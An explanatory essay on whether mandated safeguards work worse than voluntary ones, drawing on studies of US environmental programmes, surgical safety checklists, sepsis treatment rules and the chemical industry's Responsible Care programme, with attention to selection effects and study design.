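# Do safety measures built for regulators work worse than voluntary ones?

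## What is compared, and how a safeguard's effect is measured

A safeguard is any device, procedure, limit, published assessment or other measure meant to reduce a harm. Examples include the checklist a surgical team reads aloud before an operation, the catalytic converter in a car, the consent notice on a website and the risk report a company publishes with a new AI model. Organisations adopt mandated safeguards because a law or a regulator requires them. They adopt voluntary safeguards without a legal duty, usually because of their own assessment of their risks or a public pledge.

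Researchers who study regulation have long disagreed about whether measures built for regulators and voluntary measures work equally well. Some suspect that firms do the minimum for an inspector and take more care over measures they chose themselves. Others suspect that firms volunteer only for cheap measures and drop them when costs rise. Much of the research comes from environmental policy, because governments have tried both approaches many times there. US state and federal governments run perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programmes, according to *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016).

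### Four origins of a safeguard

Firms adopt safeguards for four main reasons. A statute may require a safeguard by a deadline and penalise firms that miss it. A firm may act before a statute exists because it expects one, in which case the measure is voluntary only in form. Managers may conclude from their own risk assessment that a measure is worth its cost. Or an incident may force firms to act, as when the US chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after the gas disaster at Bhopal.

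Real cases mix these origins. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 Program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) explains that companies that joined got publicity and some shared know-how, while those that refused or dropped out faced no penalty. The programme was purely voluntary on that description, but Coglianese and Nash point out that the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of the same chemicals under the Clean Air Act, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was forcing firms to phase out two of them. The fall in emissions therefore reflected voluntary pledges, the threat of regulation and a legal duty.

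Market pressure also blurs the line between voluntary and required measures. The legal scholar Inaraja Vera notes in *Voluntary Regulation* (2025) that an energy-efficiency label can be optional in law but compulsory in practice if shops will not sell products without it. Classifying a measure means judging what the firm would have done without the law or the prospect of one, which is often partly a guess.

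### From a safeguard to the harm it prevents

Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, offered a framework for judging such programmes. Its core is a product: the number of participants times the average effect per participant, plus any spillover onto firms that stayed out. For a comparison between voluntary and mandated measures it helps to divide the product further, into four factors that each run from 0 to 1:

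- **Adoption** is the share of the total risk that lies with firms which have the safeguard.
- **Fidelity** is how fully those firms carry it out in practice.
- **Efficacy** is the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents when firms carry it out fully.
- **Persistence** is the share of the period studied during which the safeguard stays in force.

Total effect = adoption × fidelity × efficacy × persistence

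The result is the fraction by which the safeguard reduces total harm. Fidelity times efficacy gives the effect per adopter, which is the safeguard's effect in the places that have it.

Adoption is measured here by the share of risk covered, because a count of firms can mislead. The EPA invited about 8,100 companies into the 33/50 Program, and the roughly 1,300 that accepted (16 per cent) had produced over 60 per cent of the 1988 emissions. A count of firms can also overstate adoption, if nine careful firms sign a pledge and the tenth, which does most of the damage, stays out.

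Now suppose that some firms in an industry choose a safeguard for themselves. They carry it out well, but they hold only 40 per cent of the risk and several of them later give it up. In a second, otherwise identical industry, a legislature orders a blunter version of the same measure. Nearly every firm complies, rather half-heartedly, and the measure stays. With invented numbers:

| | Adoption | Fidelity | Efficacy | Persistence | Effect per adopter | Total effect |
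|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.108 |
| Mandated | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.171 |

For an individual adopter, the mandated measure is less than half as effective as the voluntary one (0.20 against 0.45). But across a whole industry, the mandated measure prevents more of the harm, 17.1 per cent compared with 10.8 per cent. "Works worse" can therefore refer to the effect per adopter or the effect across the industry, and two people who disagree about mandates may each be right about one of these.

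The example also shows that the result can depend heavily on a single factor. Without persistence, the two measures score nearly the same, 0.18 and 0.19, so the mandate leads almost entirely because it lasts longer. The mandate would lose its lead if its fidelity fell below about 0.32, or if the voluntary adopters held more than about 63 per cent of the risk.

Multiplying averages is a simplification. If the most dangerous adopters are also the most careless, a plain average of fidelity will overstate the safeguard's effect, so the average should weight each firm by its risk. The formula also cannot represent measures that make matters worse, as some do.

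### Why a mandated safeguard might do less

Much of the case against mandates concerns fidelity. Paper compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement with little change in the risk, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the classic account of how it arises. The US Civil Rights Act made discrimination at work illegal without clearly defining it. In a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Edelman identified three features of a law that leave employers to work out what counts as compliance: ambiguous terms, rules that dictate procedure, and weak enforcement. Employers respond by creating new offices and posts, and other employers copy the responses that survive legal challenge. In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors described how employers set up grievance procedures to protect themselves from liability, whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination,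 and how judges could come to accept the mere existence of these procedures as evidence of a reasonable effort.

Krawiec makes a broader criticism in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. In fields from environmental law to securities, American law reduces or removes the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, but Krawiec finds little evidence that such structures reduce forbidden conduct. Both arguments apply best to laws that reward firms for having a compliance structure. A firm has less room to merely appear compliant when a rule limits a measured outcome and inspectors check it.

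Measurement has its own weakness, though, because a firm can tune its product to the regulator's test conditions, and the product may then perform differently under other conditions. In an extreme case, Volkswagen fraudulently sold diesel cars that ran their full pollution controls only during laboratory tests.

A deadline may also make a safeguard less effective. A firm that must have one in place by a fixed date has reason to buy or copy one quickly rather than spend another year tailoring one to its own hazards. Once it has complied, it has little reason to start again.

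The last argument concerns motive. Its best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

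| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The popular explanation, motivation crowding, is that parents had felt an obligation to the teacher, the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy, and the obligation did not return when the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini also develop an explanation based on information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they came late too often, and thought the centre might even exclude their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Applied to firms, this second explanation may be the more worrying one, because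 a mandate with a small penalty could replace an open-ended fear of lawsuits and lost reputation with a modest, known cost. Neither explanation implies that fines fail in general, and Gneezy and Rustichini remark that nobody would come late if the fine were very large.

The finding is also less secure than its fame suggests, because ten nurseries are too few to support a general law. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) put the same situation to survey respondents and found that fines reduced lateness, as fines are normally expected to do. The fines showed very little sign of crowding out social motives and had no lasting effect once they ended. However, they recruited the respondents through Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked about imagined behaviour, which is a weaker test than watching real parents.

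India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 per cent of their average profits on social causes. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) found that firms which had been spending less than 2 per cent raised their spending after the rule took effect, while large firms which had been spending more cut theirs. A senior executive quoted by Columbia Business School recalled that giving used to build the company's reputation but was now "just about legal compliance". The study measured spending, so it cannot show how the good done by the money changed, but the pattern fits the invented example above, in which more adopt the measure but the keenest adopters do less.

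### Why a voluntary safeguard might do less

A firm usually pays for its own safeguards, while part of the benefit goes to others. Where the public judges an industry as a whole, a firm can benefit from other firms' safeguards without paying for its own, which economists call free riding. Competition makes this worse because a firm that pays for a safeguard has higher costs than a rival that does not. A manager may therefore refuse to adopt one first, even if they would accept a rule that bound every firm.

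Free riding occurs even within companies. The EPA recognised a parent company as a 33/50 participant even if only one of its plants took part, so the other plants could leave the work to that one. Coglianese and Nash report some evidence that late joiners to Climate Challenge, another American programme, relied on early joiners' reductions.

The same review gives participation figures, most of them small. Performance Track, the EPA's flagship scheme for environmental leaders, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have joined. Eleven EPA programmes on greenhouse gases together had about 2,900 member businesses in 2006. Energy Star, the efficiency label, is an exception, with more than 16,000. The programmes with the best rewards attract the fewest firms because agencies attach demanding entry conditions to them, a pattern researchers call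 the "participation paradox". An agency can raise adoption by asking for less, but the effect per adopter is then smaller.

Fidelity can also be low among voluntary adopters. The EPA's inspector general found that some Performance Track members exceeded their sector's average for violations and toxic releases, and that many had not met their commitments. Participants in the Department of Energy's greenhouse gas registry reported reductions while their emissions rose. Persistence can be low too, because a firm that faces no penalty can leave when budgets tighten or managers change. The effect of Climate Wise, an EPA programme on energy use, lasted one to two years at most.

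Mandates can also end early. The EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule on carbon pollution from power stations, in 2015. The rule's persistence was close to zero because the Supreme Court suspended it early in 2016 and ruled in 2022 that the agency had lacked the authority to issue it.

### Separating the safeguard from the firm that chose it

We cannot settle these arguments by simply comparing firms that have a voluntary safeguard with firms that lack it, because firms with attentive managers are more likely to adopt the safeguard and more likely to have good results even without it. Crediting the safeguard with results that come from the kind of firm that chose it is an error called the selection effect. Short and Toffel had to contend with it in their study of self-regulation.

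The 33/50 Program shows how large the error can be. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47 per cent over the life of the programme, and the EPA declared its goal met a year early. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined. Some of these facilities had made their own commitment and others had not, so comparing them held constant the publicity that went to the parent company. Emissions fell, but the fall was not associated with a facility's participation. Studies using other comparison groups have reached different results. One credited the programme with a reduction of about 28 per cent in its first three years. Another found that in the chemical industry the benefit disappeared once the two substances under the Montreal Protocol were left out.

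Selection can make voluntary measures look bad, too. Firms that join environmental programmes tend to be larger and release more toxic substances than firms that stay out. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7 per cent better than participants, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Joining may have made firms complacent, or the dirtier firms may have had more reason to join.

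Governments are also selective about where they impose rules. A legislature has most reason to impose a rule where voluntary effort has failed, so mandated safeguards end up covering the more reluctant firms and the hazards that are harder to control. A raw comparison will then make mandates look less effective than they are. The opposite bias arises where an industry is strong enough to block a mandate. For example, the main permit system of the US Clean Water Act exempts pollution that runs off farmland, and many states, under pressure from farming interests, have not regulated it either, which leaves voluntary programmes to deal with it.

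A before-and-after comparison with a control group removes part of the distortion. The researcher measures the change among those who got the safeguard and subtracts the change among similar people or firms who did not. In Haifa, late arrivals rose by 8.4 a week in the centres with the fine and fell by 0.8 in the others, so the estimated effect is an increase of 9.2. Comparing the two groups only while the fine was in force would have given 7.2, because the centres without the fine started from a higher level. Subtracting each group's own starting point removes such fixed differences, and the control group's change serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard.

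This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That assumption is reasonable for the nurseries, because the ones that got the fine were chosen at random. It is much less reasonable for firms that volunteer, since they may already be improving when they sign; one analysis of 33/50 found that most of the reductions credited to the program came before it began. A national law binds every firm it covers on the same day, so researchers must look for a control group across a border or among firms too small for the law to cover.

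Comparison with a control group can also hide a real effect. If a programme spreads knowledge of cleaner technology, firms outside it improve too, and the gap between members and non-members shrinks. Standard methods then misjudge the programme, as Zhou, Bi and Segerson show in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (2020). Matisoff (2015) argues that the usual statistical corrections for self-selection may also remove some of the mechanisms through which a programme works. Both are fair objections to treating a null result as proof of failure, but neither is evidence that a programme succeeded.

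### When a voluntary programme is worth having

Even a sound estimate does not settle what a voluntary safeguard should be compared with. Coglianese and Nash compare voluntary programmes with regulation, and conclude that the programmes can at most modestly supplement it and work best when firms fear a mandate. Inaraja Vera compares them with doing nothing, arguing that a mandate is often unavailable. He covers only programmes that a government agency runs, with conditions of entry, oversight and rewards such as grants, tax credits or lighter inspection, which excludes an industry's own code of conduct.

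He describes three situations in which such a programme deserves consideration. In the first, the affected industry can defeat any mandate, as with farm runoff. In the second, a mandate exists or could exist, but the regulator lacks the information to enforce it. By some estimates the United States has over 450,000 brownfields, sites whose possible contamination complicates redevelopment, and state agencies do not know where many of them are. New York offers owners tax credits and protection from liability if they come forward and clean up under supervision, and more than 715 sites have received certificates of completion since 2005. Inaraja Vera concedes that this figure does not show how many of those sites would otherwise have stayed polluted. In the third, a mandate would invite a court challenge, require the state to compensate property owners, or take too long. Carmakers' 2016 pledge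 to fit automatic braking is an example, because officials expected it to bring the technology three years sooner than a rule would.

A mandate that never passes has an adoption of zero in the formula, so a voluntary programme that prevents a tenth of the harm has a greater effect, but only if it changes what firms do. If it pays them for what they would have done anyway, its effect is also zero.

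The main objection is that a weak programme can prevent a strong law, because it lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Inaraja Vera responds with cases in which binding rules followed anyway. A voluntary EPA programme on some refrigerants began in 2007, and a ban followed in 2010. A voluntary programme on one group of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, also preceded binding rules on PFAS. These cases show that voluntary programmes do not always block mandates, but they do not show whether the programmes helped bring about the mandates or delayed them.

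He also disputes the view that voluntary programmes need a threat behind them. Some landowners stay out of conservation schemes because they fear that the agency will later use what it learns about their land to regulate them. This can be consistent with the evidence from 33/50, because companies there already had to report their toxic releases by law, so joining told the EPA little that it did not already know. A threat is more likely to backfire when the regulator depends on the volunteers for its information.

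Government-run programmes may also not last, because a later administration can close them. One American scheme, which covers a million workers, offers fewer inspections to employers that adopt voluntary workplace safety standards. The Regulatory Review's *When Should Policymakers Consider Voluntary Regulation?* reports that members of Congress introduced a bill in 2025 to write the scheme into federal law so that no future administration could abolish or defund it.

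## Surgical checklists and sepsis rules: one safeguard, adopted by choice and by order

Hospitals in many countries use nearly the same surgical checklist, some by choice and others under a government order. Most comparisons of mandated and voluntary safeguards involve different measures, so surgery offers an unusually direct test.

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies, and make sure the blood-oxygen monitor is working. Before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the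 count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the team discusses what could go wrong during recovery.

All this takes a few minutes. A hurried team can leave one nurse to tick the boxes, so a completed form is weak evidence that the team followed the checklist as intended.

### Three programmes with different results

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. A local investigator led the work at each hospital, with the administration's support. The researchers first recorded the results of 3,733 operations and told the local investigators where care was falling short. They then helped train the staff with a video, a teleconference and a visit to each site. Among the 3,955 patients who had surgery after the checklist was introduced,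 0.8 per cent died in hospital within 30 days, compared with 1.5 per cent before. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The order formally covered only the reporting, but it led to near-universal adoption. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the checklist with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

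South Carolina's programme was voluntary and open to every hospital in the state. Its twelve steps included adapting the checklist to local needs, trying it out on a small scale, and watching and coaching teams as they used it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), also led by Alex Haynes, compared the 14 hospitals that had completed the programme by the end of 2013 with the state's 44 others. After adjustment for differences between the hospitals, deaths in those that had completed the programme fell by 22 per cent relative to the rest.

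| Programme | Why hospitals took part | Deaths before | Deaths after | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-city pilot | Joined a WHO programme | 1.5% | 0.8% | None |
| Ontario | Ministry required public reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% | None |
| South Carolina | Volunteered | 3.38% | 2.84% | 3.50% before, 3.71% after |

The death rates cannot be compared across rows, because the South Carolina study covered only inpatients, while 61 per cent of the Ontario operations were day surgery. But the changes within each row suggest that the checklist saves lives when hospitals choose it and does little when a ministry asks for it. Urbach and colleagues suggest that teams may perform a checklist less well when they have not chosen to use it. The three programmes also differed in several other ways, though, and some of these differences could explain the results even if the order had no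 effect.

### Did the order weaken the checklist?

The best evidence that the order was to blame is Ontario's compliance record, which looks too high to be accurate. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted these figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients and did not fall for the rest. Much of that difference is probably a selection effect, since teams may skip a checklist when a patient is in immediate danger.

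But voluntary users were not especially thorough either. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff carried out all six for 34.2 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced and for 56.7 per cent afterwards. No comparable figure exists for Ontario, so nobody knows whether staff there were less thorough. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, reports that few researchers have looked at how teams go through the list.

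Ontario also provides a rough test of whether motive matters. Some of its hospitals started using a checklist as early as June 2008, while more than a third waited until April 2010, just before public reporting began. Urbach and colleagues assumed that the early adopters were more enthusiastic, but found no larger benefit among them. This counts against the idea that reluctance made the checklist less effective, although some early adopters may also have acted because they expected the reporting rule.

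Training is a more plausible explanation. Ontario did not require formal team training. Nearly all its hospitals (97 of 101) ran a special or educational programme, but the ministry did not standardise these, so a programme could have been a single briefing. South Carolina's programme involved months of testing and coaching. Since only the voluntary programme had intensive training, comparing the two cases cannot separate the effect of training from that of voluntary adoption.

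Scotland helps to separate them, because its hospitals adopted the checklist under a mandate accompanied by a national programme of collaborative safety work. *The WHO Safe Surgery Checklist* examined the results there and contrasted them with Ontario's "limited training and support". As summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the study covered hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 and associated the checklist with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths. Mortality had been almost flat beforehand, and patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement. The checklist was only one part of the Scottish safety programme, so it cannot be credited with the whole fall, but a large improvement is clearly possible under a mandate.

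Another possible explanation for Ontario's result is low baseline risk. A checklist has less to add where few patients die and staff already take most of the precautions. In the pilot, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the four hospitals in high-income countries, which was not statistically significant, and from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent in the four in poorer countries. A review of 25 studies, described in AHRQ PSNet's *Postoperative adverse events inconsistently improved*, likewise found fewer complications in resource-poor settings but no apparent benefit in developed countries. Ontario's result would then be normal for a rich health system, and South Carolina's would be the exception that needs explaining.

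The Ontario study was big enough to detect a large effect. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between hospitals, it had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 14 per cent fall in deaths, and would almost certainly have detected a 22 per cent fall. The odds of death fell by an estimated 9 per cent or so, with a margin of error from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. That range excludes anything like the halving seen in the pilot, but includes a modest benefit. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths every three months. The study also covered only the period from three to six months after each hospital started using the checklist, whereas South Carolina's hospitals had three years to improve.

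### How much the voluntary programmes prove

The pilot had no control group. At one hospital in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent even though the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six tracked steps stayed at 94 per cent. Better teamwork may explain the fall, since the six steps did not include the introductions and briefings. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, or the hospital's results might have improved anyway.

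The South Carolina study had the strongest of the three designs because it included a comparison group, and mortality in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. But the 14 hospitals had all finished a demanding programme, and any that joined and gave up counted among the other 44, so there may be a selection effect. Haynes acknowledged in HeraldNet's *Simple checklists for surgery save lives, a new study finds* that other differences between the hospitals might explain the result. More than a quarter of the gap also comes from a rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals that was not statistically significant.

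The programme reached only 14 hospitals, which performed nearly 40 per cent of the state's inpatient surgery, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Even if the programme caused the whole 22 per cent reduction there, the statewide reduction would be just under 9 per cent, assuming that the comparison hospitals gained nothing. Ontario's mortality fell by about 8 per cent across nearly the whole province. The comparison illustrates how wide adoption can offset a smaller effect per hospital, but it is not evidence that the two approaches work equally well, because the Ontario figure is uncertain and has no control group.

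### New York's sepsis regulations

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids help, but hospitals often miss the signs. They missed them in Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old New Yorker who died in April 2012, within days of cutting his arm in gym class. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* describes how Rory's parents campaigned for the rules New York issued the following year, known as Rory's Regulations.

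The rules require every acute-care hospital in the state to write and follow its own protocol for recognising and treating sepsis. The protocol must provide for antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with signs of poor circulation, fluids within six. Hospitals must also train their staff and report to the state how well they follow the protocol and how many patients die.

*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) covers about a million sepsis admissions between 2011 and 2015 in New York, which mandated sepsis protocols, and four states that did not (Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey). The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3 to 22.0 per cent in New York and from 22.0 to 19.1 per cent in the other states. New York's fall was 1.4 percentage points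 larger.

The researchers' headline estimate is larger, at 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 5.4. It describes the last of the ten quarters they studied, when the difference was near its peak. To account for New York's slower improvement than the other states before the rules, the researchers projected each group's earlier trend forward and measured how far the actual death rate departed from it. The result therefore depends on whether New York would have kept improving more slowly without the regulations. When Kahn and colleagues kept only the control states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the estimate was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

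Another doubt is that New York's sepsis death rate was high before the rules, so they may mainly have brought weak hospitals up to a standard that other states had already reached. Some New York City hospitals had already joined a voluntary sepsis initiative, but leaving them out gave similar results, so that initiative does not explain the improvement.

New York hospitals completed the three-hour set of treatments for 53.4 per cent of patients at first and 64.7 per cent later, according to figures quoted in *Decoding Sepsis*. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance but no clear benefit, which is a good reason to distrust compliance rates as a measure of whether a rule is working.

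Studies of sepsis deaths also have to account for changes in who gets diagnosed. When hospitals look harder for sepsis, they find milder cases, and the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if nobody's treatment improves. *Kaiser Permanente Northern California sepsis mortality reduction initiative* reports that, under a voluntary programme at this large American health system, sepsis mortality fell from 24.6 to 11.5 per cent between 2008 and 2010, while diagnoses rose from 35.7 to 98.3 per 1,000 admissions. Recorded sepsis deaths therefore rose from about 9 to 11 per 1,000 admissions. Overall mortality in Kaiser's hospitals fell by 14 per cent, so some of the improvement was probably real, but much less than the fall in sepsis mortality suggests.

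Kahn and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that the regulations had changed how often hospitals recorded sepsis in their billing data. The problem could still affect the wider literature. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of sepsis pathways in emergency departments, found a pooled fall of 2.4 percentage points in hospital deaths, but the fall came mainly from studies that used old records. Studies that followed patients forward, including the only randomised trial, found no reduction.

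### The federal reporting rule, SEP-1

In October 2015 the federal agency that runs Medicare began requiring U.S. hospitals to report whether they gave sepsis patients a fixed set of tests and treatments. This measure, called SEP-1, covers much of the same care as New York's rules. Within three hours, staff must take blood cultures, start broad-spectrum antibiotics, give fluids to certain patients, and measure lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate poor circulation.

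*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) covers 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, from two years before SEP-1 to two years after it. The researchers identified patients by vital signs and laboratory results instead of by diagnosis, to avoid counting milder and milder cases over time. Lactate testing rose from 61.9 to 77.9 per cent of patients, partly because it was already increasing. Antibiotic use continued its earlier upward trend. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for end-of-life care was 20.3 per cent before the rule and 20.4 per cent after it.

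Hospitals thus did more of what was easiest. A computer prompt can add a blood test almost at once, but the test does not treat the patient. *State-level hospital compliance with and performance in the Centers for Medicaid* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) notes that average compliance with the whole set was only 49 per cent in 2017.

SEP-1 may still have helped. The study had no control group, because the rule applied nationwide, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a benefit as large as New York's. But a smaller study of 11 hospitals around Pittsburgh also found no effect on deaths. Other studies have found that patients whose care complied with SEP-1 were more likely to survive, but this may be because the rule is easier to follow with patients who are less sick. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a 2025 study of 590 patients, found that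 those whose care fell short were older and sicker and had more confusing symptoms. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, the apparent benefit disappeared.

### Why two sepsis mandates had different results

Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Kahn and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital. At the SEP-1 hospitals these deaths also fell, from 14.0 to 13.2 per cent, but discharges to end-of-life care rose by about as much. If that shift happened faster in New York than in its control states, it would have made the New York rules look more effective than they were.

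The rules also differed. SEP-1 required hospitals to report whether they had completed a list of steps, and individual hospitals' results did not become public until July 2018, after the study ended. New York required each hospital to have a protocol, train its staff and report deaths as well as compliance. The state also publicly identifies hospitals whose death rates are higher or lower than expected, according to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*. A hospital can improve its SEP-1 score by ordering more blood tests, but that alone will not lower its death rate.

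Ontario's checklist rule, like SEP-1, required hospitals to report compliance but left the training to them, and neither rule produced a clear benefit. Scotland's checklist programme and New York's sepsis rules combined a mandate with organised training, and deaths fell in both places. South Carolina's checklist programme provided the training without a mandate, and deaths fell there too. Across these five programmes, serious training predicts the result better than a mandate does. Five programmes are too few to be conclusive, especially as they differed in their patients and starting points, but they give little support to the idea that a safeguard fails because a government required it.

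Training takes staff time, so a mandate that requires it costs hospitals more than one that requires only a form. In an editor's note quoted in HCPLive's *Impact of New York Sepsis Mandates*, Kyriacou warned that hospitals without extra funding might comply by diverting resources from other critical care. A study that counts only sepsis deaths would miss any resulting harm to other patients.

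## Chemical plants: an industry programme and government inspection

Training helps to explain why some hospital programmes saved lives and others did not, but research on the American chemical industry has concentrated on whether anyone outside the firm checks its work. The industry ran a large voluntary programme for more than a decade without requiring outside audits. Government inspectors were visiting American workplaces over the same years. In California they chose some workplaces at random, so the evidence on inspection is firmer than most evidence on voluntary programmes.

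### What members of Responsible Care promised

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most of the public did not distinguish one from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 firms produced most US chemicals by volume.

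No law required any of this, but the association had been founded to protect its members from regulation, and King and Lenox report that it was still committed to keeping outsiders from intervening. So Responsible Care was probably in part a response to the threat of regulation.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the later handling of products, and emergency planning with local communities. They specified which procedures and specialists firms should have, but set no limit on emissions, and each firm chose its own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

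Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to verify it. The association did little to enforce the codes, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

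The American nuclear industry policed itself more strictly. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### Pollution at member plants

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that American factories release. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

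Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began. To limit this selection effect, King and Lenox compared yearly improvement instead of pollution levels, and found that members improved more slowly.

They also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This test has little statistical power because few firms changed their status during the period. The results give no sign that membership sped up improvement, but the evidence that it slowed improvement is weaker.

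From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by turning critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and this effect on non-members could account for part of the fall.

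*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection differently. It used instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. One set came from the firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes less of a burden because Dow has to do some of the work anyway. Membership would also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so if they differ from those at similar plants, membership is the likely reason. A second set included whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

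A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership of the industry programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

The method would fail if Dow's engineers took a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, but that would make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it cannot explain the poor result. The exact figure is less certain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no change on average in most versions of the analysis and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution in several others.

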